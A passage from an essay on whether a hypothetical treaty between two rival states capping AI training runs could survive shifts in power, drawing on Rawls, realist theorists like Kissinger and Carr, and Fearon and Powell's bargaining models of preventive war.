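Young's worry about devout citizens is one reason to think an overlapping consensus less secure than Rawls supposed. Another is what philosophers call the assurance problem, that citizens who sincerely want to act justly may still stop cooperating if they suspect others will take advantage of them. Rawls's solution relied on public reason, the practice of defending political decisions on grounds that others can share. This practice lets citizens see that others are committed to acting justly too.

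Several critics doubt that public reason provides enough assurance. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* tries to repair Rawls's account by allowing citizens to use what it calls community-based reasoning, but concludes that even the repaired version is fragile when some people are unreasonable. This is a serious limitation, because every large society contains some unreasonable people.

McKittrick-Sweitzer finds an assurance problem in Rawls's international theory as well. Rawls's law of peoples requires peoples to keep treaties but sets no penalty for breaking them, and it generally forbids intervention against a country that respects human rights and has not attacked anyone. A people that keeps its word may therefore suffer while others cheat freely. So even if the governments of A and B both became sincerely committed to the cap, each would still need to know what was happening in the other's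 data centres, because it could not infer the other's good faith from its own.

Rawls based the modus vivendi on what he called the rational, meaning each party's pursuit of its own ends, and the overlapping consensus on the reasonable, meaning a willingness to cooperate on fair terms. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* challenges this division and argues that prudence can also motivate moderation and some regard for others, which would make the two kinds of agreement less different.

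If a moral consensus is out of reach for now and would still need inspections once achieved, A and B have less reason to hold out for one instead of relying on their pact. These arguments don't show that a consensus is as fragile as a modus vivendi, and they don't make the pact last any longer.

### How much of this applies to rival states

Horton's point about mixed reasons is the part of his reply that applies best to AI pacts. A and B already fear accidents and care about their reputations when they sign, so these reasons can support the pact from its first day. Adjustment can also work early, provided the two sides have agreed on a way to revise the cap. But they cannot count on the range of shared moral commitments that Horton expects to find among people who live together.

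McCabe's bargain transfers less well to A and B. The state promises to protect all citizens who tolerate one another, and they can complain to the courts. A and B have no state above them, so the promise not to exploit power comes from the government that holds it. McCabe also argues that people may regard the state as an unchangeable fact of modern life, but A's leaders can always regard a treaty as optional. Neither government can make the other country's schools teach tolerance.

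Some work on modus vivendi looks beyond the single state. *Modus Vivendi as a Global Political Morality* considers it as a way of judging political institutions around the world, and argues that any such approach needs some universal standards of minimally decent treatment. A's citizens might apply a similar minimum when deciding whether a deal with B is tolerable, although this is not a theory of treaties. McCabe (2025), in *Liberalism, modus vivendi, and polycentricity*, considers modus vivendi alongside polycentric governance, an alternative to theories that assume a centralised state. Relations between A and B resemble such a system at least in lacking a central authority.

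Entrenchment depends on what the two states do together. A bare cap on training runs is close to the one-off settlement that Horton sets aside, because keeping it mostly means not doing something. Exchanging incident warnings is more like the practices he has in mind, because it needs staff who know their counterparts, agreed ways of describing an incident, and a routine for following up. If engineers in both countries come to rely on the warnings, they may defend the practice even when their leaders lose interest in the cap.

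But this takes time. Northern Ireland's politicians have had nearly three decades to get used to the Good Friday Agreement and to argue within some of the same institutions. If A pulls far ahead a year after signing, the pact will depend on both sides' original reasons for signing and whatever respect they already had for treaties. A series of smaller shifts would give it a better chance, because each time the stronger side renegotiated instead of breaking out, officials in both countries would have more reason to expect the same next time. Horton's reply is therefore most convincing for a pact whose early tests are mild, but A and B cannot choose the order of their tests.

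## The realist view that accepted order is legitimate order

Horton defends the modus vivendi as one kind of settlement among several. Many scholars of international relations would say it is the only kind possible between states. No world government exists to enforce states' promises, so every treaty depends in the end on whether its parties still want to keep it. If these scholars are right, Rawls's complaint applies to all treaties and gives no special reason to distrust the pact between A and B. Some of them add that an order all the major powers accept is legitimate, even if it is unjust.

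### Is every order between states a modus vivendi?

Most treaties fit the usual definitions of a modus vivendi. Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, quotes the philosopher Gerald Gaus's definition, which is close to Rawls's but adds that the parties' relative power largely decides who gains more from the agreement. The cap on training runs fits this definition.

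But the claim is ambiguous. France could easily overrun Monaco, yet their treaties hold. A realist can reply that France would gain little from annexing Monaco, or that its government cares about its reputation. Both replies are probably right, but then the treaties rest on something other than a balance of power, and Rawls's charge of instability doesn't apply to them. Every order between states may be a modus vivendi in Horton's wide sense, but Rawls called unstable only those that fit his narrower sense.

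Even if every treaty rested on a balance of power, that would not make any of them safer, and it would still matter how soon each was likely to fail. A and B may face a large power shift within months, while the parties to a fishing treaty may not face one for decades.

### Two kinds of realist

Realists in international relations try to explain how states behave when no higher authority protects them. They include the American diplomat and historian Henry Kissinger, the British historian E. H. Carr and the German-American scholar Hans Morgenthau. Realists expect states to put their own power and security first, though none of these three thought morality irrelevant. Carr wrote that a politics of pure self-seeking was as much a fantasy as a politics of pure morality.

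Realists in political theory, such as Horton and the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003), object instead to philosophers who work out moral principles first and then apply them to politics. Muro Cabral (2023), in *Political realism, modus vivendi and agonistic democracy*, explains that these realists treat disagreement, conflict and power as permanent features of politics, and refuse to give justice absolute priority over order. They still want to distinguish legitimate government from mere domination, which separates them from advocates of *Realpolitik*.

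A person can be one kind of realist without being the other. A diplomat might expect every state to cheat and still judge them all by Kant's ethics. A follower of Williams might think that governments often keep their word even when doing so hurts their interests.

### Order and acceptance in Kissinger, Carr, Morgenthau and Bull

In *Excerpts from A World Restored*, from his 1957 book on how Europe's statesmen made peace after Napoleon, Kissinger says legitimacy "should not be confused with justice". He uses the word to mean only that states agree on which arrangements are workable and on the permissible aims and methods of foreign policy. All the major powers must accept this framework, at least to the extent that none is dissatisfied enough to try to overturn it. States in a legitimate order may still go to war, but with limited aims.

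The danger comes from what Kissinger calls a revolutionary power. Every state feels threatened to some degree, but only neutralising its opponents can reassure a revolutionary power. No state can be absolutely secure without making all the others absolutely insecure. A good settlement therefore leaves every party a little dissatisfied, because if one got everything it wanted, the others would lose nothing by wrecking the settlement.

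Kissinger wrote that peace depends on both a balance of forces and acceptance of that balance. *Henry Kissinger's Lessons for Our Crisis of Legitimacy*, in The American Spectator, quotes his warning that no order is safe without "physical safeguards against aggression". The balance deters a state that would attack whatever the terms, and acceptance means the other states need less deterring. His legitimate order is therefore sturdier than Rawls's treaty between two selfish states, which rests only on the balance.

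Carr (2016) was more suspicious of treaties. In *The Sanctity of Treaties*, a chapter of his 1939 book *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, he granted that no international community could exist unless states accepted a duty to keep their agreements. But he thought the terms of a political treaty reflect the parties' relative strength when they sign. Strong states then preach the sanctity of treaties, and weaker ones renounce them as soon as they can. In the 1930s Britain and France stopped paying their war debts to the United States while insisting that Germany was legally bound by the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles.

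Carr's account of the Locarno Treaty of 1925, in which France and Germany guaranteed their common border, comes close to Rawls's argument. Germany had proposed a similar pact in 1922, and France, then confident of its strength, had refused. By 1925 each feared the other about equally, so both wanted a treaty. Ten years later Germany no longer feared France, and in 1936 it sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty required it to leave demilitarised. Carr concluded that the central problem of international politics was how to bring about change peacefully. He thought states would respect treaties only if they had some political means of revising them.

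Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), regarded the balance of power as inevitable but unreliable. Nobody can measure a nation's power exactly, so a prudent government tries to be somewhat stronger than its rival in case it has miscalculated. The rival does the same, and both end up seeking superiority. Morgenthau thought the European balance had worked in earlier centuries partly because the rulers shared a moral outlook that restrained them before rival powers had to. This makes him awkward to cite against Rawls, since it means the most successful balances had moral support.

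The Australian scholar Hedley Bull (1932–1985) belonged to the English School, which studies the rules and customs that states share even without a common government. His chapter *The Balance of Power and International Order* uses the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel's definition, in which a balance exists when no power can dominate the rest. The chapter appears in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), where Bull treats the balance as one of the institutions of international society, along with international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. These institutions depend on one another, because law and diplomacy would mean little if one state could ignore all the others, and the balance is steadier when rivals can talk. Bull observed that even during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union recognised each other's sovereignty and exchanged ambassadors.

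### From acceptance to legitimacy

Realists who equate legitimacy with acceptance start from the fact that states disagree about justice and have no common parliament to settle the matter. If legitimacy meant justice, each government would call the order legitimate when it was winning and illegitimate when it was losing. But rivals can sometimes agree on workable terms and on some limits to how they pursue their aims. Once they do, each has a recognised way to press its complaints, and fewer complaints lead to war. These realists conclude that the order the major powers accept is legitimate in the only sense they can share.

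This is plausible as an account of sociological legitimacy, and Kissinger claims little more than that. Showing that governments ought to comply requires a moral premise, for instance that peace between armed states is so valuable that they should respect any accepted order that secures it. Rossi thinks such an argument may be worth making, but he points out that the goods the order produces, rather than consent, would then justify it. On this reasoning, A should keep the cap because it makes a catastrophe less likely, and both governments' acceptance of the cap is only evidence that it is workable.

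Williams wanted a stricter test that still did not begin from a theory of justice. He held that the first political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state that terrorises its subjects has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. He therefore proposed the "basic legitimation demand", which requires a state to be able to offer each person it coerces an explanation of its power that makes sense to them as a justification, given their beliefs and their time. The state cannot simply point to its success in coercing them, because might does not imply right. As Muro Cabral notes, legitimacy in this sense is a matter of degree.

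Williams was writing about states and their subjects, and B is not A's subject as long as it can refuse A's demands. If A gained a decisive advantage and began to dictate terms, their relationship would look much more like rule. A would then owe the people of B a justification other than its strength. If B obeyed only because resistance was hopeless, the order would fail Williams's test even if it lasted for a century.

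In *On Realist Legitimacy*, Wendt (2016) argues that neither Williams nor Horton solves what he calls the puzzle of legitimacy, which is how some people can have a right to rule others if all are equals. People can accept a decision without authorising anyone to make it. For example, train passengers may all go along with the loudest man's view on whether the window should be open without giving him any right to decide.

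A realist can answer that a treaty gives nobody a right to rule, since each government binds only itself by signing. This seems a good answer for a pact that concerns only A and B, but it doesn't help if they also enforce the cap on others. Suppose they agree to cut off the chip supply of any country that starts a large training run. Their acceptance of this arrangement does not explain why a country that never signed should obey them.

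### Acceptance under duress

In March 1939 Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, signed away his country's independence in Berlin after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. German troops occupied the city the same day. If a signature were all that mattered, the occupation would have been legitimate. Rossi raises this objection to theorists who ground legitimacy in whatever stable agreement people reach. If only the agreement counts, it hardly matters whether people reached it at gunpoint or under the influence of propaganda.

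Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state procured it "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure as well, but the conference instead adopted a separate declaration that condemns such pressure but does not void the resulting treaties. Article 75 also allows for terms that other states lawfully impose on an aggressor.

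Coercion is hard to prove, too. In 1973 the International Court of Justice agreed that a treaty made under the threat of force is void, but it would not set aside a fisheries agreement between Iceland and Britain on that ground. Iceland had complained that the Royal Navy was using force around the time of the agreement. The court found the complaint too vague and unsupported by evidence.

Article 52 gives the realist a reply to the objection about duress. Kissinger's definition of legitimacy includes agreement on permissible methods, and states have agreed that threatening to bomb a capital is not one of them. A realist can therefore call Hácha's declaration illegitimate by today's accepted rules, without appealing to a theory of justice. Rossi considers a similar reply for citizens, which adds a simple ban on coercion. He argues that a ban strong enough to protect people's autonomy reliably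 would need moral commitments about as weighty as Rawls's, which the realist can avoid only by accepting a weaker ban.

The weakness of the ban matters for AI pacts. A pact would be void if A threatened to bomb B's data centres unless B signed, but probably valid if A withheld advanced chips until B signed, however desperate B was. Threats of cyberattack are a less clear case, because lawyers disagree about how much damage an attack must do to count as force. Williams would exclude more pacts, since he held that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. But his principle is much harder to apply to a government, whose officials may not know how far fear influenced them.

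### Acceptance withdrawn

Rossi also holds that a sound claim to legitimacy should be "immune from contingent shifts in political leverage". An order that is legitimate only because the parties accept it fails this standard, because A could withdraw its acceptance once it pulled ahead. The pact would then lose its legitimacy just when B most needed to appeal to it.

The realist's best reply is to distinguish the terms of an order from the way its members change them. Kissinger says that legitimate and revolutionary orders both change, but a legitimate order changes "through acceptance", while a revolutionary order has to impose its measures by force. As Horton also argued, a party that has grown stronger can seek new terms without abandoning the agreement. If A instead started training above the cap, B could accuse it of violating a procedure that A had accepted. B's complaint would be justified,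 but A might stop caring about the procedure once its position had improved.

Carr's own record shows how difficult this can be. In the first edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis* he described the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, as the nearest thing in recent years to peaceful change on a major issue. He removed the passage from the second edition, published after the war. Kissinger draws a different lesson from the crisis. Hitler appealed to national self-determination, the principle behind the Versailles settlement, so the Western powers half believed they were correcting an injustice. They recognised his real aims only after he seized Bohemia and Moravia.

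Renegotiation can preserve an order if the rising power has limited aims. If it wants domination, each concession makes it stronger. A power with limited aims and one that wants domination may make the same requests at first.

### Governments and the people they rule

Kissinger defines an order as legitimate if the major powers accept it, so it does not need the consent of small states or ordinary people. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves in a series of partitions, which they used to keep their gains in balance. All three accepted the result, but it would be strange to call it legitimate in any sense that mattered to the Poles.

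Buchanan and Keohane offer a rival standard. They deny that the consent of states is enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little real choice. They want the continuing consent of democratic states, but also require that the institution not commit or support serious injustices, that it provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and that its conduct match its declared aims and procedures. It must also release enough reliable information for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions and to contest its goals.

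The pact between A and B could fail this standard even if both governments were delighted with it. B might use the inspections as a pretext for monitoring its own scientists, or the two might present a cartel as a safety measure. The standard also comes closer than Kissinger's to providing the immunity Rossi wants. If A's lead grew but the pact still reduced the risk of disaster, it would deserve as much respect as before.

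A realist will reply that governments, not their people, sign and break treaties. If A refused to deal with B until B's people could freely approve the terms, there would be no pact, and A would seem to be demanding a revolution in B. This is a strong practical argument, and Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for standing institutions, not for a treaty between two rivals. But a realist who cares about stability can't ignore public opinion altogether. The rulers who accepted the Vienna settlement of 1815 did so without the support of many of their subjects, and according to The National Interest's *Kissinger's Counsel*, the forces that undid it included nationalism and the revolutions of 1848.

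### When A's lead doubles

Suppose A is seven months ahead of B when they sign, and fourteen months ahead a year later. On Kissinger's account, the outcome depends on what A wants. If it only wants a higher cap, the two can renegotiate. If its leaders conclude that they could now be safe from B for good, they have adopted the aim of a revolutionary power, and B will no longer believe any promise they make. A longer lead makes this more likely because absolute security becomes easier to attain.

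A might also use the pact's principle to argue against it. Kissinger thought that every settlement needs a legitimising principle by which the parties judge which claims to take seriously. For A and B, that principle would probably be that nobody should build an AI system its makers can't control. A could announce that it had solved the control problem and that the cap no longer served its purpose. The claim might be true, but B would find it hard to check and, like the Western powers in 1938, hard to dismiss.

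The problem is worse when there are only two powers. Bull distinguished a simple balance, between two powers, from a complex one among three or more. A state that falls behind in a complex balance can look for allies, but in a simple one it can only build up its own strength, which for B means the large training runs that the cap forbids. Bull also noted that preserving the balance of power may require states to break international law. So B might secretly exceed the cap, or sabotage A's data centres, and sincerely claim to be defending the order. If Morgenthau was right that nobody can measure power exactly, B may do this when A's lead is smaller than B thinks.

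Rawls asked whether a pact can survive a change in relative strength, and the realist view mostly shifts that question to the parties' acceptance of the pact instead of answering it. Acceptance still helps, because it gives A a reason to renegotiate instead of walking out, and Rawls's two selfish states have no such reason apart from their reputations. But a large shift in strength strains the balance and A's acceptance at the same time.

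Kissinger's main evidence that acceptance can last is the Vienna settlement. Under it, the great powers avoided war with one another for nearly forty years, and in 1818 they readmitted a defeated France to their councils. His claim that the settlement survived for almost exactly a century is generous, since Britain and France were at war with Russia by 1854 and Prussia redrew the borders of central Europe by force between 1864 and 1871. The great powers also had years between crises in which to adjust, whereas A and B might need to renegotiate every few months. If A keeps gaining, B will make most of the concessions, and Kissinger's condition that every party be only a little dissatisfied will soon stop holding for B.

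## Bargaining models: when a shift in power breaks an agreement

Horton and Kissinger both expected a state that grows stronger to ask for better terms. Its rival could in principle grant them every time, so it is not obvious why a shift in power should ever end in sabotage or war. Political scientists have studied this question with formal models in which each state is a single calculating player with no moral attachment to its agreements, much like the two selfish states in Rawls's treaty example.

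### Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

Suppose A and B disagree over how to divide something worth 1. A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 0.1. So A can expect 0.6 from fighting (0.7 minus 0.1) and B can expect 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such divisions exist under very broad conditions because war is costly. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on one. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), in widely used textbooks the view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced the older view that states simply seek victory.

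One reason bargaining fails is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to win concessions. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A and B would have the same difficulty with a cyberweapon, because demonstrating it would help the other side build a defence.

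Fearon's other main reason for war is the commitment problem, which can lead to fighting even when both sides have complete information. He also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thought them less important. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these are commitment problems too. Two claimants could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds as in a war and without the losses, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

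### The promise a rising state cannot make

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand each year, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war gets its way from then on. The rising state is weak in the first year and stronger in every later year.

From the second year on, the rising state will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war, since nobody can hold it to an earlier promise to ask for less. The declining state expects this. To keep the peace, the most the rising state can do is let the declining state have everything at stake in the first year. The declining state will fight if one very good year followed by permanently worse terms is worth less to it than fighting at today's odds.

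Fearon points out that the declining state in this model fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States worried about the bargaining power Iraq would gain by controlling much of the world's oil, though it did not expect Iraq to invade it. The political scientist Jack Levy describes the motive differently, as a wish to fight now rather than risk fighting later in worse conditions. He contrasts this with preemptive action, by states that do not want war but feel they have no choice. If B were about to overtake A, A might act preventively to keep B from dictating terms on trade or borders, even if it never expected B to bomb it.

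The declining state has a commitment problem as well. If it could bind itself to fight next year instead of accepting worse terms, the rival's new strength would give it no extra bargaining power, and the declining state would have no need to fight now. But both sides know that next year the declining state will prefer giving way to fighting.

In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because a stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria would have had to accept it. But he doesn't claim that Germany's fear of Russian growth caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear probably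 made them more willing to risk war.

Powell generalised the argument. Each side can use force to lock in an expected share of the benefits, but doing so destroys some of them. The bargaining surplus is what the two sides save by not fighting, which equals the total benefits minus what both could lock in by force. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than this surplus in a single period, because the rising side then has too little to offer the other.

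The same condition covers wars that begin because striking first is a great advantage. Powell explains that a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts power against itself. Fearon compares these states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. In the example above, no division is safe if A's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when it strikes first than when B does.

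### The same shift, fast and slow

One can extend Powell's reasoning to a shift that takes several years. As an illustration, suppose that A is ahead and B is catching up. Their pact yields a benefit worth 1 a year, which they can share however they like. A benefit next year is worth d times as much as the same benefit this year, where d is called the discount factor. If the pact breaks down, each side pays a cost of c once, and the winner keeps the whole benefit from then on. A's chance of winning is p now and p′ after a shift lasting n years. A keeps the peace only if

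(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) + dⁿ[p′/(1 − d) + c] ≥ p/(1 − d) − c

The right-hand side is what A can expect from breaking the pact now. The left-hand side is the most that peace could be worth to A. Its first term is the value of receiving the entire benefit for n years, the most B could give up while the shift is under way. The rest is the most B could credibly leave to A afterwards. B could get (1 − p′)/(1 − d) − c by fighting at that point, so it would never accept less, and A can get at most what remains.

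Suppose d = 0.9, c = 1, p = 0.7 and p′ = 0.3. Receiving the benefit forever is then worth 10, and breaking the pact now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to A. If the shift takes one year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A, so A breaks the pact. The table shows the results for slower shifts. Its last column uses Fearon's harsher assumption that after the shift B makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, which leave A with no more than it could get by fighting.

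| Years the shift takes | Breaking the pact now | Peace, if B is as generous as it can credibly be | Peace, if B takes all it can after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.60 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.14 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.63 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.06 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 6 | 7.13 | 6.17 |

A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in every row. If B is generous, the pact can survive when this fall is spread over four years, but not over three. If B takes all it can, the fall must be spread over at least seven years for the pact to survive.

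The numbers are invented. The example assumes that both states know all the figures and are indifferent to risk, and that B hands over the whole benefit during the shift. It also assumes that A's chance of winning falls evenly over the period and then stays constant. The even decline matters because if the chance stayed at 0.7 for three years and collapsed in the fourth, A would keep the pact for three years and break it just before the collapse.

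A series of small shifts can also break a pact. If A's strength fell from 0.7 to 0.5 in one year and then stayed there, peace would be worth up to 6.4, so A could tolerate the fall. But if A expects another fall of the same size the year after, peace is worth at most 5.14 and A breaks the pact at once, though neither fall would have been enough on its own. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) argues more generally that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A slow shift is therefore safer than a fast one of the same size, but it can still lead to war if it goes on long enough.

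The result depends on the cost of a breakdown. If c were 2 instead of 1, breaking the pact now would be worth only 5, and peace could be worth 5.5 even with a one-year shift. This is encouraging if A and B both believe a breakdown would lead to a reckless race to build systems nobody can control. It is less so if B expects its new strength to make its own cost of fighting low, because that cost helps make B's later restraint credible.

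Patience makes A more worried about decline, even though caring about the future usually helps people who deal with each other repeatedly. If d were 0.95, the shift would have to take thirteen years for the pact to survive, or eight if the cost of a breakdown doubled along with the total value of the benefit.

### Hidden programmes and uncertain forecasts

In the example, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) observes that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments a state chooses to make. If B's investment is perfectly visible, A can threaten to attack before it makes B stronger, so B has no reason to begin. If B can hide the investment, it may hope to finish a weapon before A finds out. Because A knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building anything.

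*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a summary of this research from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which insists that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran would say the same if the programme were not peaceful, so its rivals learn very little from the statement. AI would often be ambiguous in the same way, since a data centre that trains a customer-service system can also train one that finds weaknesses in military networks.

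Inspections could therefore make a secret breakout harder and stop A from attacking because of a false alarm. But visibility deters B only if A has time to act after seeing the investment and before suffering its effects. Building a data centre gives some warning, whereas a better training method might give none. B must also believe that A would attack, which is doubtful if B has nuclear weapons. B might then exceed the cap openly, and A might accept it.

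More information can also make matters worse. Powell argues that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted. Once British leaders concluded that he would insist on a free hand in eastern Europe, they preferred fighting to satisfying him. If inspectors confirmed that B would overtake A within a year, A would have a stronger motive to act than if it only suspected so.

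Uncertainty about how power will shift, as distinct from uncertainty about what a rival is hiding, can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know what shifts are coming and has them estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in earlier ones. The worked example suggests why. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning will either make the one-year fall from 0.7 to 0.3 or stay at 0.7. Peace is then worth up to 4.6 to A with the fall and 8.2 without it. On average, A does better by keeping the pact as long as it puts the chance of the fall below about 61 per cent. A could therefore rationally keep a pact that it would break if it were sure of the fall, so whether a pact lasts may depend a good deal on how confident each government is in its forecasts of AI progress.

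### Pacts that limit the source of power

If both sides can see a dangerous shift coming, the rising state has a reason to make it smaller. Fearon noted that a state might give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. He suggested that this was the point of "compensation" in older European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. The AI equivalent might be a leading state letting its rival buy more advanced chips.

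*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a model in which shifts in power never lead to war if both sides have complete information and can negotiate over whatever determines their power. Chadefaux points out that states do sometimes bargain over these sources of power, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes.

A cap on AI training is a bargain of this kind. A can check month by month whether B is keeping to the cap, while A is still strong enough to respond. If B instead promised not to exploit a lead, A could test that promise only after B had overtaken it, when it would be too late to respond. A cap therefore partly answers the worry that every safeguard added to a pact is just another promise the stronger side can break, but only if A can detect a violation before it changes the balance of power.

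The cap can save the pact without freezing the balance. In the example, if B is generous, a cap that stretches the shift from two years to four would be enough. So would one that allows a one-year shift but keeps A's chance of winning at or above about 0.46.

However, the cap covers only one source of AI capability, as Finke's point about data and algorithms implies, and Chadefaux's result is much less reassuring when states cannot bargain over everything that matters. A poorly chosen cap could even speed up a shift in power if A's main advantage was computing power and B was better at algorithms.

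A further problem is that each revision of the cap may affect later bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. However, Powell reports Fearon's later finding that such concessions do not lead to war as long as small ones produce only small changes in power. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side keeps agreeing because it is slightly better off doing so than fighting.

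An agreement can break down when a small concession produces a jump in power, as when a strip of land includes the only mountain pass. How big the jump must be depends on which state proposes the terms. If the dissatisfied state does, a jump of any size can be enough. If the other state does, and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the chance of winning must jump by at least 0.25 under Powell's formula.

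For A and B, this favours frequent small revisions of the cap over rare large ones, provided that more computing power brings gradual gains. But there may be a threshold above which an AI system can take over most AI research and improve itself quickly. Raising the cap past it would be like handing over the mountain pass, and the two governments might not know where the threshold was.

### The model applied to advanced AI

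In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. No earlier agreement would then bind that country, so its rivals might attack first, even though they would gladly accept a credible promise to share the benefits instead. Delaney finds essentially the same argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

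A decisive advantage makes peace much harder to sustain in the worked example. Suppose B will eventually be able to crush A at no cost to itself. A's chance of winning then falls to zero, and B cannot credibly promise to leave A anything after the shift. Even if B gave A the entire benefit in the meantime, the shift would have to take at least nine years for A to prefer peace.

Some of Delaney's readers reject the premise. One puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, arguing that even superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably. Another expects other governments to see advanced AI as a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread gradually, as those of computers did. Delaney's figure and the first reader's are both personal judgements. In the model, though, preventive action depends on the declining state's own estimate, so A might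 attack to prevent a decisive advantage that B would never have gained.

Delaney also discusses how a state might make its promises believable. Better lie detection could show whether leaders intended to keep a treaty, although they might sincerely intend to keep it and later change their minds. A more direct solution would be an AI system that refused to help its own government overpower other countries. Such a system would hold the rising state to its promise after it grew stronger, whereas the rising state in Fearon's model cannot bind itself in advance. But A would need to know that B had not secretly retrained the system or built another one that obeyed.

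### Limits of the models

In these models, peace means only that nobody fights. When A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over four years, the pact may survive, but A's share of the benefit drops from between 0.6 and 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.4. If B demands a much higher cap in return for continued peace, A may agree, and the result will count as a success in the model even though the two states have given up the protection they originally wanted.

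The models also assume that fighting settles the dispute permanently. If A sabotages B's data centres and B rebuilds them within months, A has suffered the losses of fighting and only delayed B. Preventive action is then much less attractive than in the worked example, where winning secures the whole benefit for ever. It becomes attractive again if a few months are enough for A to gain a decisive advantage.

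Real states contain factions with different interests. Powell describes a case in which both countries would be better off at peace, but one country's ruling faction starts a war because victory would help it stay in power. Its domestic opponents would gain from a deal that prevented the war, but they cannot credibly promise to share power with it later. A's government might similarly break the cap if staying in office depended on being seen to win the AI race.

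A pact can also fail without a shift in power. Powell shows that a state may prefer fighting if guarding the status quo for ever costs more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship, even though he apparently expected deterrence to work. This risk is one reason for a cap on training, which could make it cheaper for A and B to stay level.

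Fearon acknowledged that states always lack a common enforcer and always have secrets, so these facts alone cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, the models can show that a faster shift in power or a less damaging breakdown makes an AI pact more fragile, but they cannot give the probability that the pact will fail in a given year.

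Applying the condition to A and B would also require values for p, p′ and c, which nobody knows. It isn't even clear what winning a contest over AI would mean. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that even tests on ordinary wars are difficult, because they require measuring how leaders expected power to change, not just how much power their countries had.

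## Institutionalist replies: how rules and repeated dealings hold an agreement together

In the bargaining models, a rising state cannot credibly promise restraint. Institutionalists, a school of international relations theorists, accept that states are self-interested and that no world government rules them. But they stress that governments deal with each other repeatedly, on many subjects, under rules they already share. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argued that this gives a government reasons to keep an agreement even when it would gain on the issue at hand by breaking it. If he is right, A and B could keep their pact through some shifts in power without becoming friendlier.

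### Why repetition helps

Each year, A and B separately decide whether to comply with the cap on training runs. If both comply, each gets 3, and if both breach it, each gets 1. If only one breaches, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single year, each state does better by breaching, whatever the other does, so both breach and get 1 when they could have had 3.

If the game has no fixed end, a breach has a price. Let each state comply until the other breaches, and never again after that. With d as the discount factor, as before, complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). A state that breaches gets 5 once and then 1 a year, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Compliance is therefore at least as good as breach if

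3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. So each state will comply, with no enforcer and no goodwill, as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one.

In theory, cooperation would break down if both states knew which year would be the last. Neither would have a reason to comply in that year, so neither could offer cooperation then as a reward for complying the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Keohane cites the political scientist Russell Hardin, who doubted that real players would reason this way when the end is far off.

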